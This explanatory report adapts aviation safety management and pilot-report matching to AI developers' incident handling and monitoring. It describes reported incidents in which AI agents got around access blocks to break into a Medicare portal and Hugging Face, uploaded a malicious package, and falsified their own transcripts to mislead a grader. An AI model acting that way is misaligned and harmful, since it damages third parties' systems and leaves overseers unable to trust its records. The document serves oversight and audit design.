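Suppose a developer has a rule that test agents may connect only to approved websites. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team, relays similar advice to restrict outbound connections to what is necessary. The notice followed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Now suppose the developer's logs show a test agent downloading files from an unapproved site.

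Investigators should first establish whether the restriction was on. If an engineer switched it off to finish a test and forgot to turn it back on, the restriction may be sound, and the company should correct the practice. The FAA says that retraining or counselling is quite often enough. It also wants the company to ask why the person did not follow the procedure, because the answer can change the remedy. If engineers turn the restriction off every week because it blocks software their tests need, more training will not help, and the company has to design a rule that people can work with.

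Now suppose the restriction was on, but the agent asked an approved download service to fetch the page. This is realistic, because OpenAI's agents used third-party browsing and download services to collect statistics from an Australian health agency, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). In this scenario, every engineer followed the rule, but the agent still reached a forbidden site. The company should redesign the control, perhaps by taking such services off the list, because reminding engineers to keep the restriction on would not help.

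The case is harder when the only barrier is an instruction telling the agent to stay on approved sites, and the agent ignores it. The instruction was the control, and it did not work. If the company records this, instead of treating the agent as a disobedient employee and just retraining the model, someone has to ask what will stop the next model from doing the same thing.

A reviewer can test a developer's judgment by sorting its last ten corrective actions into those that correct people's practices and those that redesign controls. If nine of the ten are reminders or training sessions, the developer is probably blaming people for bad controls.

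### Warning outsiders and keeping records

Section 5.57 requires an airline that identifies a hazard to tell any outside organisation that contributes to the safety of its services and could address the hazard. In another Flyslow example, a pilot reports that the aircraft's flight management system turned the wrong way at a waypoint. The crew corrected the turn in daylight, but they might not have noticed it at night, and high ground surrounds the airport. Flyslow notifies the aircraft's manufacturer, which notifies the supplier of the navigation database. Flyslow's one-sentence notice names the aircraft, the waypoint, the approach and the airport. An airline may leave out confidential details, including how it found the hazard.

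For an AI developer, § 5.57 would cover organisations such as its cloud provider and the makers of tools that its agents use. The FAA notes that customers and competitors will not typically qualify, because they do not contribute to the safety of the service. That is too narrow here, because the developer also needs to tell customers whose files an agent may delete, competitors whose models may behave the same way, and the owner of any system that an agent has entered. The section also has no deadline, and the developer's rule should have one. The evaluator can then compare the date staff confirmed each hazard with the date of the first notice.

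§ 5.97 sets out how long an airline must keep its records:

| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Outputs of risk management | As long as the control remains relevant |
| Outputs of safety assurance, such as audit results and investigations | 5 years |
| Safety training records | As long as the person works there |
| Safety communications and hazard notices | 24 consecutive months |

These periods would suit a developer, with two additions. The airline does not have to keep a risk analysis if it judged the risk acceptable and added no control, although the FAA considers it good policy to keep everything. A developer should have to keep these analyses, because after an incident a reviewer will want to read the decision to accept the risk. The five-year period covers only the outputs of assurance, not the raw data behind them, so a developer also needs a separate period for agent logs.

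### Management of change

The international framework in Appendix 2 to Annex 19 is less detailed than Part 5 on most of these points. As amended, its assurance component has three elements: an airline must measure its safety performance, its progress towards its objectives and the effectiveness of its controls; manage change; and monitor its safety management processes to maintain or improve them. ICAO mentions internal audit as one way to do the measuring, but does not list eight sources of data, set periods for keeping records or require an airline to notify outsiders of a hazard.

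Management of change is the element to borrow from ICAO, which requires a process to identify changes that may affect safety risk and to manage the risks they create. Part 5 spreads the same idea across several sections. An airline monitors its environment for changes under § 5.71 and looks for them again under § 5.73, while risk management begins with an analysis of procedures that the airline is developing or revising. Part 5 doesn't require anyone to keep a single list of changes. In the Flyslow example, the tool room changed its tracking system, and the problem was discovered only because an employee reported it.

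A developer changes its systems far more often than an airline does. The evaluator should ask for one list of the quarter's changes, covering models, tools, permissions, training environments and monitor settings. For each change, the file should show who looked for new hazards beforehand and whether anyone retested the existing controls afterwards. Giving a model in training access to the open internet, for example, is a major change, because a mistake that used to produce a wrong answer can now damage someone else's computer.

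ICAO limits this duty to changes affecting a provider's products or services. As with incident investigations, a developer should extend the duty to models it never plans to release.

### The Medicare portal case

OpenAI's break-in at an Australian government website shows how the checklist works on a real incident. The company has apologised, its chief strategy officer has answered questions in parliament, and the government has published almost 100 pages of emails and text messages.

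On 18 June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model for internal use. IT-Online, which quotes the company's statement at length, reports that the model lacked the full set of safeguards found in OpenAI's public products. One of its tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on the published documents, reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agent then turned to a portal with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that when the agent was blocked from some information on the portal, it got around the blocks. It ran commands on the server and retrieved internal files. OpenAI says it found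 no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's medical records.

Nobody noticed the Medicare break-in for almost two months. After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI searched the records of billions of earlier runs, and its security team had documented the break-in by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 29 days after the internal record and 84 days after the break-in. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Someone else could have found and used the same weakness in the 34 days between OpenAI's internal record and the shutdown.

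OpenAI did badly on monitoring. Its agent failed to get past one agency's access controls before it broke into another's server, and a monitor that flagged the failed attempt might have prevented the break-in. The Australian government also missed the break-in. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might have stayed undiscovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

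Kwon also said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in ways they should not. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported his example, in which the company alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than 84 days, but it is a single case chosen by the company.

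OpenAI is reviewing about 50 petabytes of data from old runs, going back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The review uses around 7,000 dedicated processors and costs more than $500,000 a day, and OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations. The review depends on records that OpenAI happened to keep. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar Australian cases, though this is the company's account of its own search.

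The other Australian incidents show why analysis across sources matters. Besides the failed attempts at the health institute, OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a health reporting system in Victoria. In New South Wales, a model retrieved system settings and logs through a public crime-mapping tool. Each incident looks minor, and it is unclear whether the Victorian information was meant to be public. But in all of them, a model working on an ordinary research question went further into a government system than a human researcher normally would.

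Kwon said the notice was late because the company wanted to understand more of the facts and its staff saw the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical people. He said OpenAI had learned that it was better to inform people early, even with partial information. Flyslow's one-sentence notice is a good model for early notice, since OpenAI could have written one like it in August. But if § 5.57 had applied to OpenAI word for word, it would not have required the company to notify Services Australia, because the agency contributes nothing to the safety of OpenAI's products.

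A developer's procedure should also require it to correct an earlier notice as soon as it learns that something in the notice was wrong. In its September email, OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems. Eight days later, the agency repeated this in a briefing for its minister. But in the late-September statement that IT-Online reproduces, OpenAI lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The company may have learned more in the meantime, or may have used the word differently. Either way, an agency that believed the email could have decided not to change its passwords.

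Services Australia would also have failed parts of the checklist. OpenAI sent its email to an address for tip-offs from the public and described a "security vulnerability", which made it easy to underrate. The email went unread for almost 36 hours. Staff rated the incident as low impact, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it. The institute came up only when someone from the minister's office asked whether the agency had involved it.

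A reviewer inside OpenAI would still have to find out the following, because the public record does not settle it:

| Requirement | What the public record cannot show | What to ask OpenAI for |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, § 5.71(a)(1) | Whether a monitor covered the June run, and whether it raised an alert that someone dismissed | The monitor's coverage and alerts for 18 June |
| Employee reports, § 5.71(a)(7) | Whether any employee noticed the behaviour before August | Confidential reports and team messages from June and July |
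| Executive assessment, § 5.73 | Which executives knew between 12 August and 10 September | Escalation records and minutes |
| Practice or control, §§ 5.73 and 5.75 | Whether OpenAI's rules allowed this model to use the internet without full safeguards | The procedure in force in June and any approved exceptions |
| Notification, § 5.57 | Who decided to wait, and who chose the email address | Drafts of the notice and the approvals for it |
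| Correction, § 5.75 | Whether the new alarm works on models other than the one in the New South Wales case | Test results for the alarm, including missed cases |

Australia's deputy prime minister met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news story reposted by Head Topics. If the report is right, either nobody had told Altman about the breach by then, or he knew and did not formally pass it on.

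The remedy depends on what OpenAI's rules required. If they required full safeguards for any model with internet access and a team skipped those safeguards, the company needs to enforce its rules. If they allowed an unreleased model to go online without full safeguards, the company needs to change them. OpenAI's new alarm is a redesigned control, which suggests that the rules were at fault but does not prove it.

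On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident but did not release the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that cites the Guardian. The government may therefore know more than it has published. One recommendation is to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this recommendation creates no duty yet and has no start date. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have both told parliament they would welcome mandatory reporting, and have acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves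 whether to disclose such incidents.

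## How airlines check pilots' reports against flight data

Like an AI developer after an incident, a pilot who has flown a bad approach can often choose whether to disclose it, because nobody outside the cockpit noticed. An airline that analyses its flight data can pick a type of event that pilots must report, count how often it appears in the recordings, and calculate the reporting rate, which is the share of those recorded events for which a pilot also filed a report.

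### What happens to a pilot's report

A US airline can use the voluntary Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) as part of the confidential reporting system that Part 5 requires. The airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union set up a program by signing a memorandum of understanding. By January 2009, 73 airlines had joined, according to *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009), an audit by the Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the US Department of Transportation (DOT).

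Suppose a crew climbs 400 feet past the altitude that a controller assigned. Under ASAP, the case goes through these steps:

1. The pilot files a report with the airline's ASAP manager within 24 hours.
2. The manager forwards it to the event review committee, on which the airline, the union and the FAA each have a representative.
3. The committee decides whether to accept the report. It rejects reports that involve criminal activity or an "intentional disregard for safety".
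4. If the committee accepts the report, it can recommend a correction, such as simulator training for the crew or a better altitude check for all crews.
5. The airline makes the correction, and the FAA closes the case without fining the pilot or suspending the licence.

The committee decides by consensus. If the members cannot agree about an apparent violation, or about a pilot's qualifications or medical fitness, the FAA's representative decides. The FAA gave an example of intentional disregard in which a first officer said he had inspected the outside of the aircraft but had not checked the top of the wing for ice. The flight ended in an emergency landing.

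In 2009, a pilot's protection also depended on whether there was evidence of the event besides the pilot's report. If there was none, the FAA took no action and the airline could not use the report to start disciplinary proceedings. If there was other evidence, the FAA sent a warning notice or a letter of correction. The airline still could not punish the pilot based on the report, but it could require more training. The FAA has since revised its guidance, so the current version is a better starting point for anyone copying these terms.

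NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) dates from 1975. Pilots report to NASA, which neither employs nor licenses them, although the FAA pays most of the program's cost. The FAA waives penalties for many unintentional violations that a pilot reports to NASA promptly. NASA's analysts remove the details that identify the airline, add the report to a public database and alert the authorities to hazards. They send accident reports to government investigators instead of adding them to the database.

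NASA has no committee that can tell an airline to retrain a crew or rewrite a procedure. An airline that wants to compare reports with its flight recordings has to use reports from its own system, because NASA's reports no longer identify the flight.

### What the Inspector General criticised

The 2009 audit was prompted by a complaint about a fatal accident. On 16 January 2006, two pilots in El Paso ran up an engine at the gate while mechanics looked for an oil leak, and a contract mechanic was killed. The pilots reported the accident through ASAP within 24 hours, and the event review committee accepted the report. An FAA inspector who thought the pilots had been reckless complained to the Inspector General.

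The FAA's representative on the committee had once flown for the same airline. The airline and the union received the report immediately, but he first saw it at the committee's meeting, seven days after the accident. He later gave the airline and the union a copy of the other inspector's confidential complaint.

The DOT Office of Inspector General argued that ASAP should exclude accidents, because the programme exists to bring out information that would otherwise stay hidden and government investigators examine accidents anyway. The FAA refused because it thought that pilots who trusted ASAP might be more candid in a report written within a day than in an interview with an investigator, and that the committee could correct a danger before the official investigation ended. The Inspector General replied that aviation professionals know they must be candid with federal investigators, who usually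 reach the scene within hours. This dispute matters little for a reporting rate, because fatal accidents do not go unreported.

Disagreement over discipline did more damage to the programme. In the FAA's own surveys, 50 percent of respondents in 2005, 16 percent in 2006 and 25 percent in 2007 said that people saw ASAP as an amnesty. The 2006 survey had only 12 participants, so the changes from year to year mean little. But pilots at Delta, American Airlines, US Airways and Comair withdrew from ASAP in disputes over what could happen to a pilot after a report. Delta's union objected even to the airline interviewing pilots who had reported. At American, the airline and the union could not agree on whether the airline could discipline a pilot if it had learned of the event independently, as it can from flight data.

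The Inspector General also found that the FAA was learning little from the reports. One airline had 310 reports in one quarter, but the FAA's summary listed three improvements and included nothing about the other reports. Another airline named missed checklist items as its most serious problem in early 2006 and still had the problem two quarters later. The Inspector General took repeated reports of the same problem as a sign that a programme was ineffective, but they may also mean that more pilots have started reporting. An airline could check flight recordings to see which explanation is right for altitude errors, but a missed checklist item often leaves no trace in the data.

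The FAA fully accepted seven of the eight recommendations, including sending reports to its representatives sooner, training them to be impartial and building a national database. It accepted the eighth in part, agreeing to define "intentional disregard" more clearly but declining to exclude accidents.

### What the aircraft records

An airliner records hundreds of measurements, called parameters, throughout a flight, including speed, height, engine power, flap position and the pilots' movements of the controls. Many aircraft carry both a crash-protected recorder, which investigators recover after an accident, and a quick access recorder, whose data the airline can copy routinely.

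In flight data monitoring, software compares data from every flight with preset limits, as Airbus explains in *Flight Data Analysis (FDA), a Predictive Tool for Safety Management System (SMS)*. A value outside a limit is called an exceedance. The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, gives the example of an aircraft that is too far above or below the correct glide path on approach, or too far to one side of the runway's centreline.

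Exceedance counts depend on the limits chosen. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, notes that the definition of a hard landing varies with the aircraft type and the airline. GE Aerospace's *Intro to FDM and FOQA* (2025), a slide presentation, shows an average of 24.5 events per 100 flights. Nichanian, Li and Braithwaite, in *Analysis of event severity of Flight Data Monitoring versus pilots’ reporting rate*, counted about three per 100 flights at a European airline. The eightfold difference probably reflects what each programme counts more than how well the pilots fly. A reviewer therefore cannot compare two airlines by their exceedance counts unless both use the same definitions.

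Analysts then have to validate the flags, because a faulty sensor or a brief gust of wind can trigger one. Unchecked radar data can also be misleading. When an aircraft's collision-avoidance system tells the pilots to climb or descend, the aircraft sends messages to the ground. *EVAIR Safety Bulletin No 9*, from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, reports that 13 radars recorded 27,156 such events in 2011, of which 21,496 contained erroneous messages. A small group of aircraft with particular equipment sent alerts continuously, and up to seven radars could record the same false event.

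Validating reports takes a lot of work. Between 30 January and 1 September 2012, FAA staff reviewed 99,792 records of possible air traffic occurrences, drawn from automatic alerts and employee reports. They confirmed 2,692 cases in which aircraft had come closer together than the rules allow. The remaining records were not necessarily false alarms, since some may have concerned other problems, but treating the unchecked total as a count of such cases would have greatly exaggerated the problem.

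Most analysts work with de-identified data, which do not show who was flying. Only a gatekeeper, usually a pilot the union trusts, can connect a flight with its crew. If the analysts need the crew's account, they ask the gatekeeper, who phones the pilots and passes on their explanation without their names. Airlines usually delete the link between flight and crew after a while, so anyone comparing the data with pilots' reports has to do it before then.

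According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Flight Safety Digest* (2004), ICAO's requirement for a non-punitive programme to analyse flight data from larger aeroplanes took effect on 1 January 2005. Part 5 doesn't require such a programme, but American airlines can ask the FAA to approve one.

### What agreements with pilots allow and forbid

Pilots accept routine monitoring because agreements limit how the airline can use the data. A typical agreement lets the airline count exceedances, compare airports and aircraft types, change its training and have the gatekeeper call a crew. It forbids managers to look up who flew a particular approach or to discipline someone based on the data, with exceptions for deliberate or reckless acts. The FAA similarly promises not to use data from programmes it has approved in enforcement cases unless the act was criminal or deliberate.

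Pilots also worry about who else might get the data. A federal statute, 49 U.S.C. 40123, and Part 193 of the aviation regulations restrict what the FAA can release when an airline gives it safety information voluntarily. GE Aerospace marks its slides with a notice that these provisions may protect such information from disclosure. They do not stop the airline's own managers from misusing the data, so pilots need the agreement as well.

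Matching reports with recordings strains these agreements because it can identify pilots who did not report. Flybe, then a large British regional airline, promised in its operations manual that it would not normally discipline anyone who reported an incident. But the manual, as reproduced by EUROCONTROL, also treated a failure to report as "serious misconduct". Under such a rule, an exceedance with no matching report could lead to discipline. Under the ASAP terms of 2009, an honest pilot could also lose some protection if a recording matched to their report counts as other evidence of the event.

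An airline should agree on terms with its pilots before it matches their reports against flight data. The agreement should limit the results to counts of missing reports and the reasons for them, let only the gatekeeper see which crews did not report, and rule out punishment for missing reports found through matching. A pilot who did report should keep the same protection even if the event was also recorded. The gatekeeper can still invite a crew to file a late report without penalty.

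### Matching reports to recordings

The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose an event that pilots must report. If reporting is optional, a missing report may mean only that the pilot did not think the event was worth one.
2. Define the event in recorded parameters, and make sure that pilots are working to the same definition. If the manual asks for a report when an approach is "significantly fast" but the software flags anything more than 15 knots over the target, many mismatches will come from the wording.
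3. Validate the flags before looking at the reports. An analyst who knows that a pilot reported an event may be more willing to accept a doubtful flag.
4. Match by flight, using the date, flight number, aircraft and time. Both pilots may report the same event, so merge duplicates first. EUROCONTROL merges them in its own database, while the airline association IATA counts every report in its database separately.
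5. Explain every mismatch in both directions. An exceedance without a report may be a reporting failure, while a report without an exceedance may reveal a fault in the data.

At a hypothetical airline, pilots must report any landing after an approach that was more than 15 knots too fast at 500 feet. Over 10,000 flights, analysts validate 320 exceedances and pilots file 90 reports.

| | Pilot reported it | No report | Total |
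|---|---|---|---|
| Exceedance in the data | 60 | 260 | 320 |
| No exceedance in the data | 30 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Total | 90 | Unknown | Unknown |

The reporting rate is 60 divided by 320, or 19 percent. The airline should not divide all 90 reports by 320, because 30 of them do not match any exceedance on its list.

The gatekeeper could phone a random sample of the 260 crews that did not report to ask why. Some may not have noticed their speed. Others may have noticed but thought it harmless, not known about the rule, forgotten to report it after a long day, or feared the consequences. If most crews did not notice, a promise of better protection will not produce more reports, but a clearer speed warning in the cockpit might.

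The airline also looks into the 30 reports that match nothing. Suppose the recorder had failed in 12 cases, and in another 10 the aircraft was fast but within the limit. In five, the pilot wrote down the wrong flight number, and in the last three, an analyst had dismissed a genuine flag.

The airline then corrects its figures. The five misnumbered reports become matches. The three dismissed flags go back on the list as exceedances and also become matches. The airline stops counting the ten reports of approaches within the limit, but keeps them as useful warnings. That leaves 323 exceedances, 80 reports and 68 matches. The corrections barely change the reporting rate, which is now 21 percent.

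### Estimating the events that neither source caught

Some fast approaches may appear in neither source. Statisticians can estimate how many with a method biologists use to count fish. The biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

In the original figures, 60 of the 90 reported events also appear in the flight data. If the reports are a fair sample of all events, the data catch two-thirds of them. The 320 recorded exceedances would then be two-thirds of the total:

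320 × 90 / 60 = 480

The two sources together contain 350 different events, 320 from the flight data and 30 that only pilots reported. Neither source would have captured the other 130.

This estimate assumes that both sources cover the same flights and use the same definition of an event. It also assumes that every exceedance and every report is a real event, and that the two are matched accurately. Within each source, every event must have the same chance of appearing, and appearing in one source must not make an event more or less likely to appear in the other.

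Errors in matching greatly affect the estimate. With the corrected figures, it is 323 × 80 / 68, or 380 events. Investigating 30 reports lowered the airline's estimate by 100 events but changed its reporting rate by only about two percentage points.

The last assumption is the hardest to meet. A very fast approach is easier for the software to detect and harder for a pilot to ignore than one just over the limit. Suppose all 30 unmatched reports had been real events that the recorder missed, so the original figures were right. Now divide the events by severity:

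| | Serious | Minor | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceedances in the data | 80 | 240 | 320 |
| Pilot reports | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Events in both | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Reporting rate | 60% | 5% | 19% |
| Estimated total | 100 | 600 | 480 |

Estimated separately, the two groups add up to 700 events. Estimated together, they come to only 480, because most of the events found in both sources are serious, which makes both sources look more thorough than they are. The margin of error from chance alone is roughly 60 either way, so even the top of that range is far below 700.

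The estimate can also be too high if pilots report mainly what they think the recorder will miss, because the overlap will then be small. Separating serious from minor events removes part of the error, but events within each group still differ. An airline should therefore treat the reporting rate, broken down by severity, as its main result, and the estimated total as a rough indication of how much both sources may be missing.

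### What published comparisons have found

No airline appears to have published a reporting rate under its own name. The closest thing is a study by Nichanian and colleagues, which used data from an unnamed major European airline for June 2019 to May 2021. They checked whether a pilot had filed a safety report about each of 3,702 flight-data events from 123,140 flights. Pilots had reported 398 of the events, or 11 percent. The airline sorted the events by the kind of accident they might lead to.

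| Possible accident | Recorded events | Events with a report | Reporting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-air collision | 173 | 93 | 54% |
| Flying into terrain | 307 | 55 | 18% |
| Loss of control | 895 | 149 | 17% |
| Leaving the runway | 2,327 | 101 | 4% |
| All | 3,702 | 398 | 11% |

The overall figure mostly reflects the runway events, which make up almost two-thirds of the total. These had the lowest reporting rate and the highest average severity on the airline's index. Nichanian and colleagues suggest that crews are busiest during take-off and landing and get fewer warnings of runway dangers than of terrain. They also cite Sieberichs and Kluge, who found that pilots report problems with weather, equipment or procedures more readily than their own mistakes. Nichanian and colleagues could not separate these explanations because they did not know what the reports contained and did not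 interview the pilots.

A simpler explanation for the high reporting rate for collision risks is that the group includes collision-avoidance alerts, which pilots must report, as well as altitude errors, which they don't have to report. In the first of the study's three periods, alerts made up 49 percent of the 128 events, or about 63, and pilots reported 71 of the 128. If they reported every alert, they reported only about eight of the 65 altitude errors. The paper does not give the actual split, but the overall rate could hide a very low rate for events that pilots don't have to report.

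Severity affected reporting less than one might expect. Pilots reported only 20 percent of events in the top band of the index. The rate was smallest in the second-lowest band, at 6 percent, and rose to 14 percent in the lowest. The researchers attribute this to collision-risk events, which pilots report often but which have fairly low severity scores. An airline that broke its reporting rate down by severity alone would miss this, so it needs to consider the type of event as well.

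In the paper's data, short-haul crews reported 291 of 3,028 events (9.6 percent) and long-haul crews reported 107 of 674 (15.9 percent). Nichanian and colleagues write that the two groups did not differ significantly in their reporting, but a standard chi-square test on these counts gives a value of about 22.6, which would arise by chance far less than once in a thousand times. The difference may still come from the mix of events or from a few particular crews, but the airline had good reason to look into it.

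The researchers started from the flight data and looked for matching reports. They did not count reports without a recorded event, so their figures cannot be used to calculate a two-source estimate. The 11 percent shows how much the airline would miss by relying on reports, but not how often its pilots broke a reporting rule, because most of the reports were optional.

A smaller study, *Towards more integrated safety management tools for airlines*, combined crew reports with flight data from one airline to link human factors to flight deviations. Its abstract calls the work a demonstration on a small dataset and gives no reporting rate.

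For collision-avoidance alerts, EUROCONTROL presents pilots' reports alongside radar records but doesn't match them. Pilots reported the most alerts at cruising altitude, while radar recorded the most around airports. A third of the radar-recorded alerts in 2011 occurred between about 1,000 and 3,000 feet, mostly because of light aircraft below controlled airspace. Differences in how the data were collected could explain the whole discrepancy, so it doesn't show that pilots fail to report alerts near airports. The radar data came from only two air traffic providers, while airlines reported from all over Europe and sent in mainly the cases they wanted an answer on.

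The same problem exists in American air traffic control. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) found that about half of the events controllers reported confidentially were missing from the FAA's quality assurance database, so managers at the facility did not know about them. Some of these events may not have involved aircraft coming too close to each other, so the figure does not mean that half of all such cases were missing.

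The DOT Office of Inspector General recommended adding the missing cases to the official count. The FAA objected that combining the data would be legally and technically difficult, and said its automatic detection system already captured the vast majority of cases. The Inspector General knew of no attempt to compare the reports with the system's alerts, and thought the FAA was assuming that they overlapped. FAA staff investigated an alert only if the aircraft had kept less than 70 percent of the required distance from each other. At some facilities, including those in Honolulu and San Juan, the equipment did not work with the system. The Inspector General had the better argument, because the FAA could have supported its claim by matching a sample of reports to alerts.

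### What each source misses

Flight data show what the aircraft did but rarely why. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski used radar data from nine million flight hours to see whether pilots obeyed collision-avoidance alerts. They classed only 38 percent of the alerts as followed. In 58 percent, the crew did not follow the instruction or flew in the opposite direction. Compliance was much higher 12 seconds after the alert, but crews still responded incorrectly to almost a third of the alerts.

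The radar cannot show whether these pilots were startled, misread the display or thought they knew better. *TCAS RA Survey* includes a case from November 2011, in which a controller had trouble reading the altitudes on a radar display and cleared a Finnair aircraft to descend towards a Thomas Cook one. The Finnair crew received an alert instructing them to climb but continued down, and the other aircraft, which had obeyed its own alert, then had to reverse direction. The Finnair crew reported that they had kept the other aircraft in sight throughout, which a recording of height and speed could not have revealed. That does not excuse ignoring the alert, but it suggests that pilots need to be taught to follow the instruction even when they can see the other aircraft.

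Many hazards, such as a confusing chart, a misheard instruction or a crew close to falling asleep, do not show up in flight data. An airline that relied on this data alone would learn about them only if they caused an exceedance.

Reports can explain an event but don't reliably show how often it happens. In 2011, the rate of collision-avoidance alerts that airlines reported to EUROCONTROL fell by 19.7 percent, while the rate in IATA's worldwide database rose. EUROCONTROL could not yet tell whether the general fall in its reports that year was due to safer flying, more traffic or less reporting.

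An independent record can help answer that question. Between the 2009 and 2010 fiscal years, the number of errors in which American controllers let aircraft get too close rose by 53 percent, from 1,234 to 1,887. The FAA attributed most of the increase to better reporting. But the number also rose, from 353 to 489, at the centres that handle high-altitude traffic, where an automatic system had been detecting such errors for years. The DOT Office of Inspector General concluded that part of the increase was real. Almost a quarter of the total increase came from a change in what counted as an error. The FAA's safety oversight office had withdrawn a waiver for closely spaced landings in Southern California, so 147 landings that would previously have been routine were counted as errors.

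## Making the same check at an AI developer without a flight recorder

An AI developer can compare its staff's reports with its computer logs, much as an airline compares pilots' reports with flight data. But the developer first has to find out which of its agents' runs left logs, and whether anyone could have altered them.

The developer also has two kinds of account to check: the reports its staff file and an agent's description of its own work.

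### The records a developer may hold

An agent log stores a run's prompts, written reasoning, and outputs. It usually also includes the agent's tool calls (commands sent to other software) and the replies. Gateways and servers record which systems a run connected to and which account it used. Monitors flag suspicious runs. Customers complain about lost files, and outsiders such as security researchers send warnings. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* lists several such sources at the company, including automatic monitoring of its coding agent, security monitoring, and reporting channels for outside users.

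| Record | Required by rule? | Agreed contents? | Agreed limits? | Coverage and retention | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight data | Recorder: yes. Routine analysis: under ICAO's standards for larger aeroplanes, but not under Part 5 | Yes, such as height and speed in fixed units | Each airline presets them | Every flight of an equipped aircraft; the airline deletes the link to the crew after a while | Pilots cannot edit the data, but the airline holds them |
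| Agent log | No common rule | No | No | Differs between products, tests and training | The agent writes much of it, and the developer decides what to keep |
| Tool calls | No common rule | Partly: command, time, reply | Only if someone wrote down what the run may do | Same as the agent log | Good if software outside the agent's reach records them |
| Network and access records | No common rule | Mostly: time, destination, account | A list of approved destinations, if there is one | Often broad, but may not identify the run | Good if the agent cannot reach them |
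| Monitor flags | No common rule | No | The developer sets them and may change them at any time | Only runs that the monitor covers | The developer builds and tunes the monitor |
| Customer complaints | No common rule | No | No | Only harm that customers notice | Good until support staff sort them |
| Outsiders' notices | No common rule | No | No | Only events that reach outsiders' systems | The best of the six |

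The lack of agreed limits causes the most trouble. An airline can decide that 15 knots over the target speed is too fast on every approach. For an AI developer, the limit depends on what somebody authorised, because the same delete command may be what the customer wanted in one run and a disaster in the next.

Developers can write down what an agent is allowed to do before each run. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post of 31 August, Anthropic asks outside firms that test its models' hacking abilities to state in every prompt which targets, actions and parts of the network are in scope, and to give their monitors the same information. An action outside that scope is then the closest thing an agent has to an exceedance. A developer could extend the practice to all its agents.

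Network records have a different weakness, because OpenAI let many research runs share one credential for the internal server from which agents installed software. If that server records a forbidden action under the shared credential, investigators still have to work out which run was responsible. An airline would have the same difficulty if all its aircraft used one flight number. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research runs in early July 2026, after agents had taken over the server.

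### An agent's own account of its run

Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, and developers call this text the chain of thought. An auditor should treat it as a self-report, like a pilot's. It can help explain why something happened, but it is weak evidence of what happened.

One reason is that the account can be wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking test in which its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The model wrote in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet connection was real, but then concluded that the connection was simulated, partly because the system's clock showed the year 2026. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Anyone who read only the reasoning might have closed the case as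 a harmless exercise.

Agents can also falsify the record. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the July attack on Hugging Face, which METR examined with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The agents expected an automated grader to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to alter them. METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents had a way to run one command while the transcript displayed another. A tool-call log is therefore reliable only if the agent cannot influence how it is written, just as a pilot cannot change the airspeed on a flight recorder.

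Training can also make the reasoning less informative. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained models on their chain of thought in a fraction of runs. It tries to avoid this because a model might learn to hide its actual reasoning. A reviewer should ask whether this happened with the model under review.

The agents' reasoning is still worth reading. METR used it to establish that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task, which no network record could have shown. For each incident, the reviewer should compare what the agent wrote, what the tool calls contain, and what a system outside the agent's reach recorded. If the three don't match, someone should investigate why, even if the run did no harm.

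### A substitute for the matching procedure

The airline procedure starts from a nearly complete recording of every flight. A developer can get part of the way there in five steps.

1. **Map where agents run and which runs leave logs.** The map should cover training, tests, employees' own use, customers' use and outside testing firms. The reviewer should count runs from a source other than the logs, such as the system that schedules them or the cloud bill. If the schedule lists 240,000 runs and the company has logs of 200,000, then 40,000 are missing.
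2. **Pick two or three types of event that the records can show.** Good candidates are an agent connecting to a system that is not on its approved list, using a password nobody gave it, or deleting files outside its assigned folder. "Deceptive behaviour" is a poor candidate because two readers may disagree about whether it occurred.
3. **Match the events to filed reports.** The reviewer can use the run number, the time and the affected system. Runs that belong to one incident should count once.
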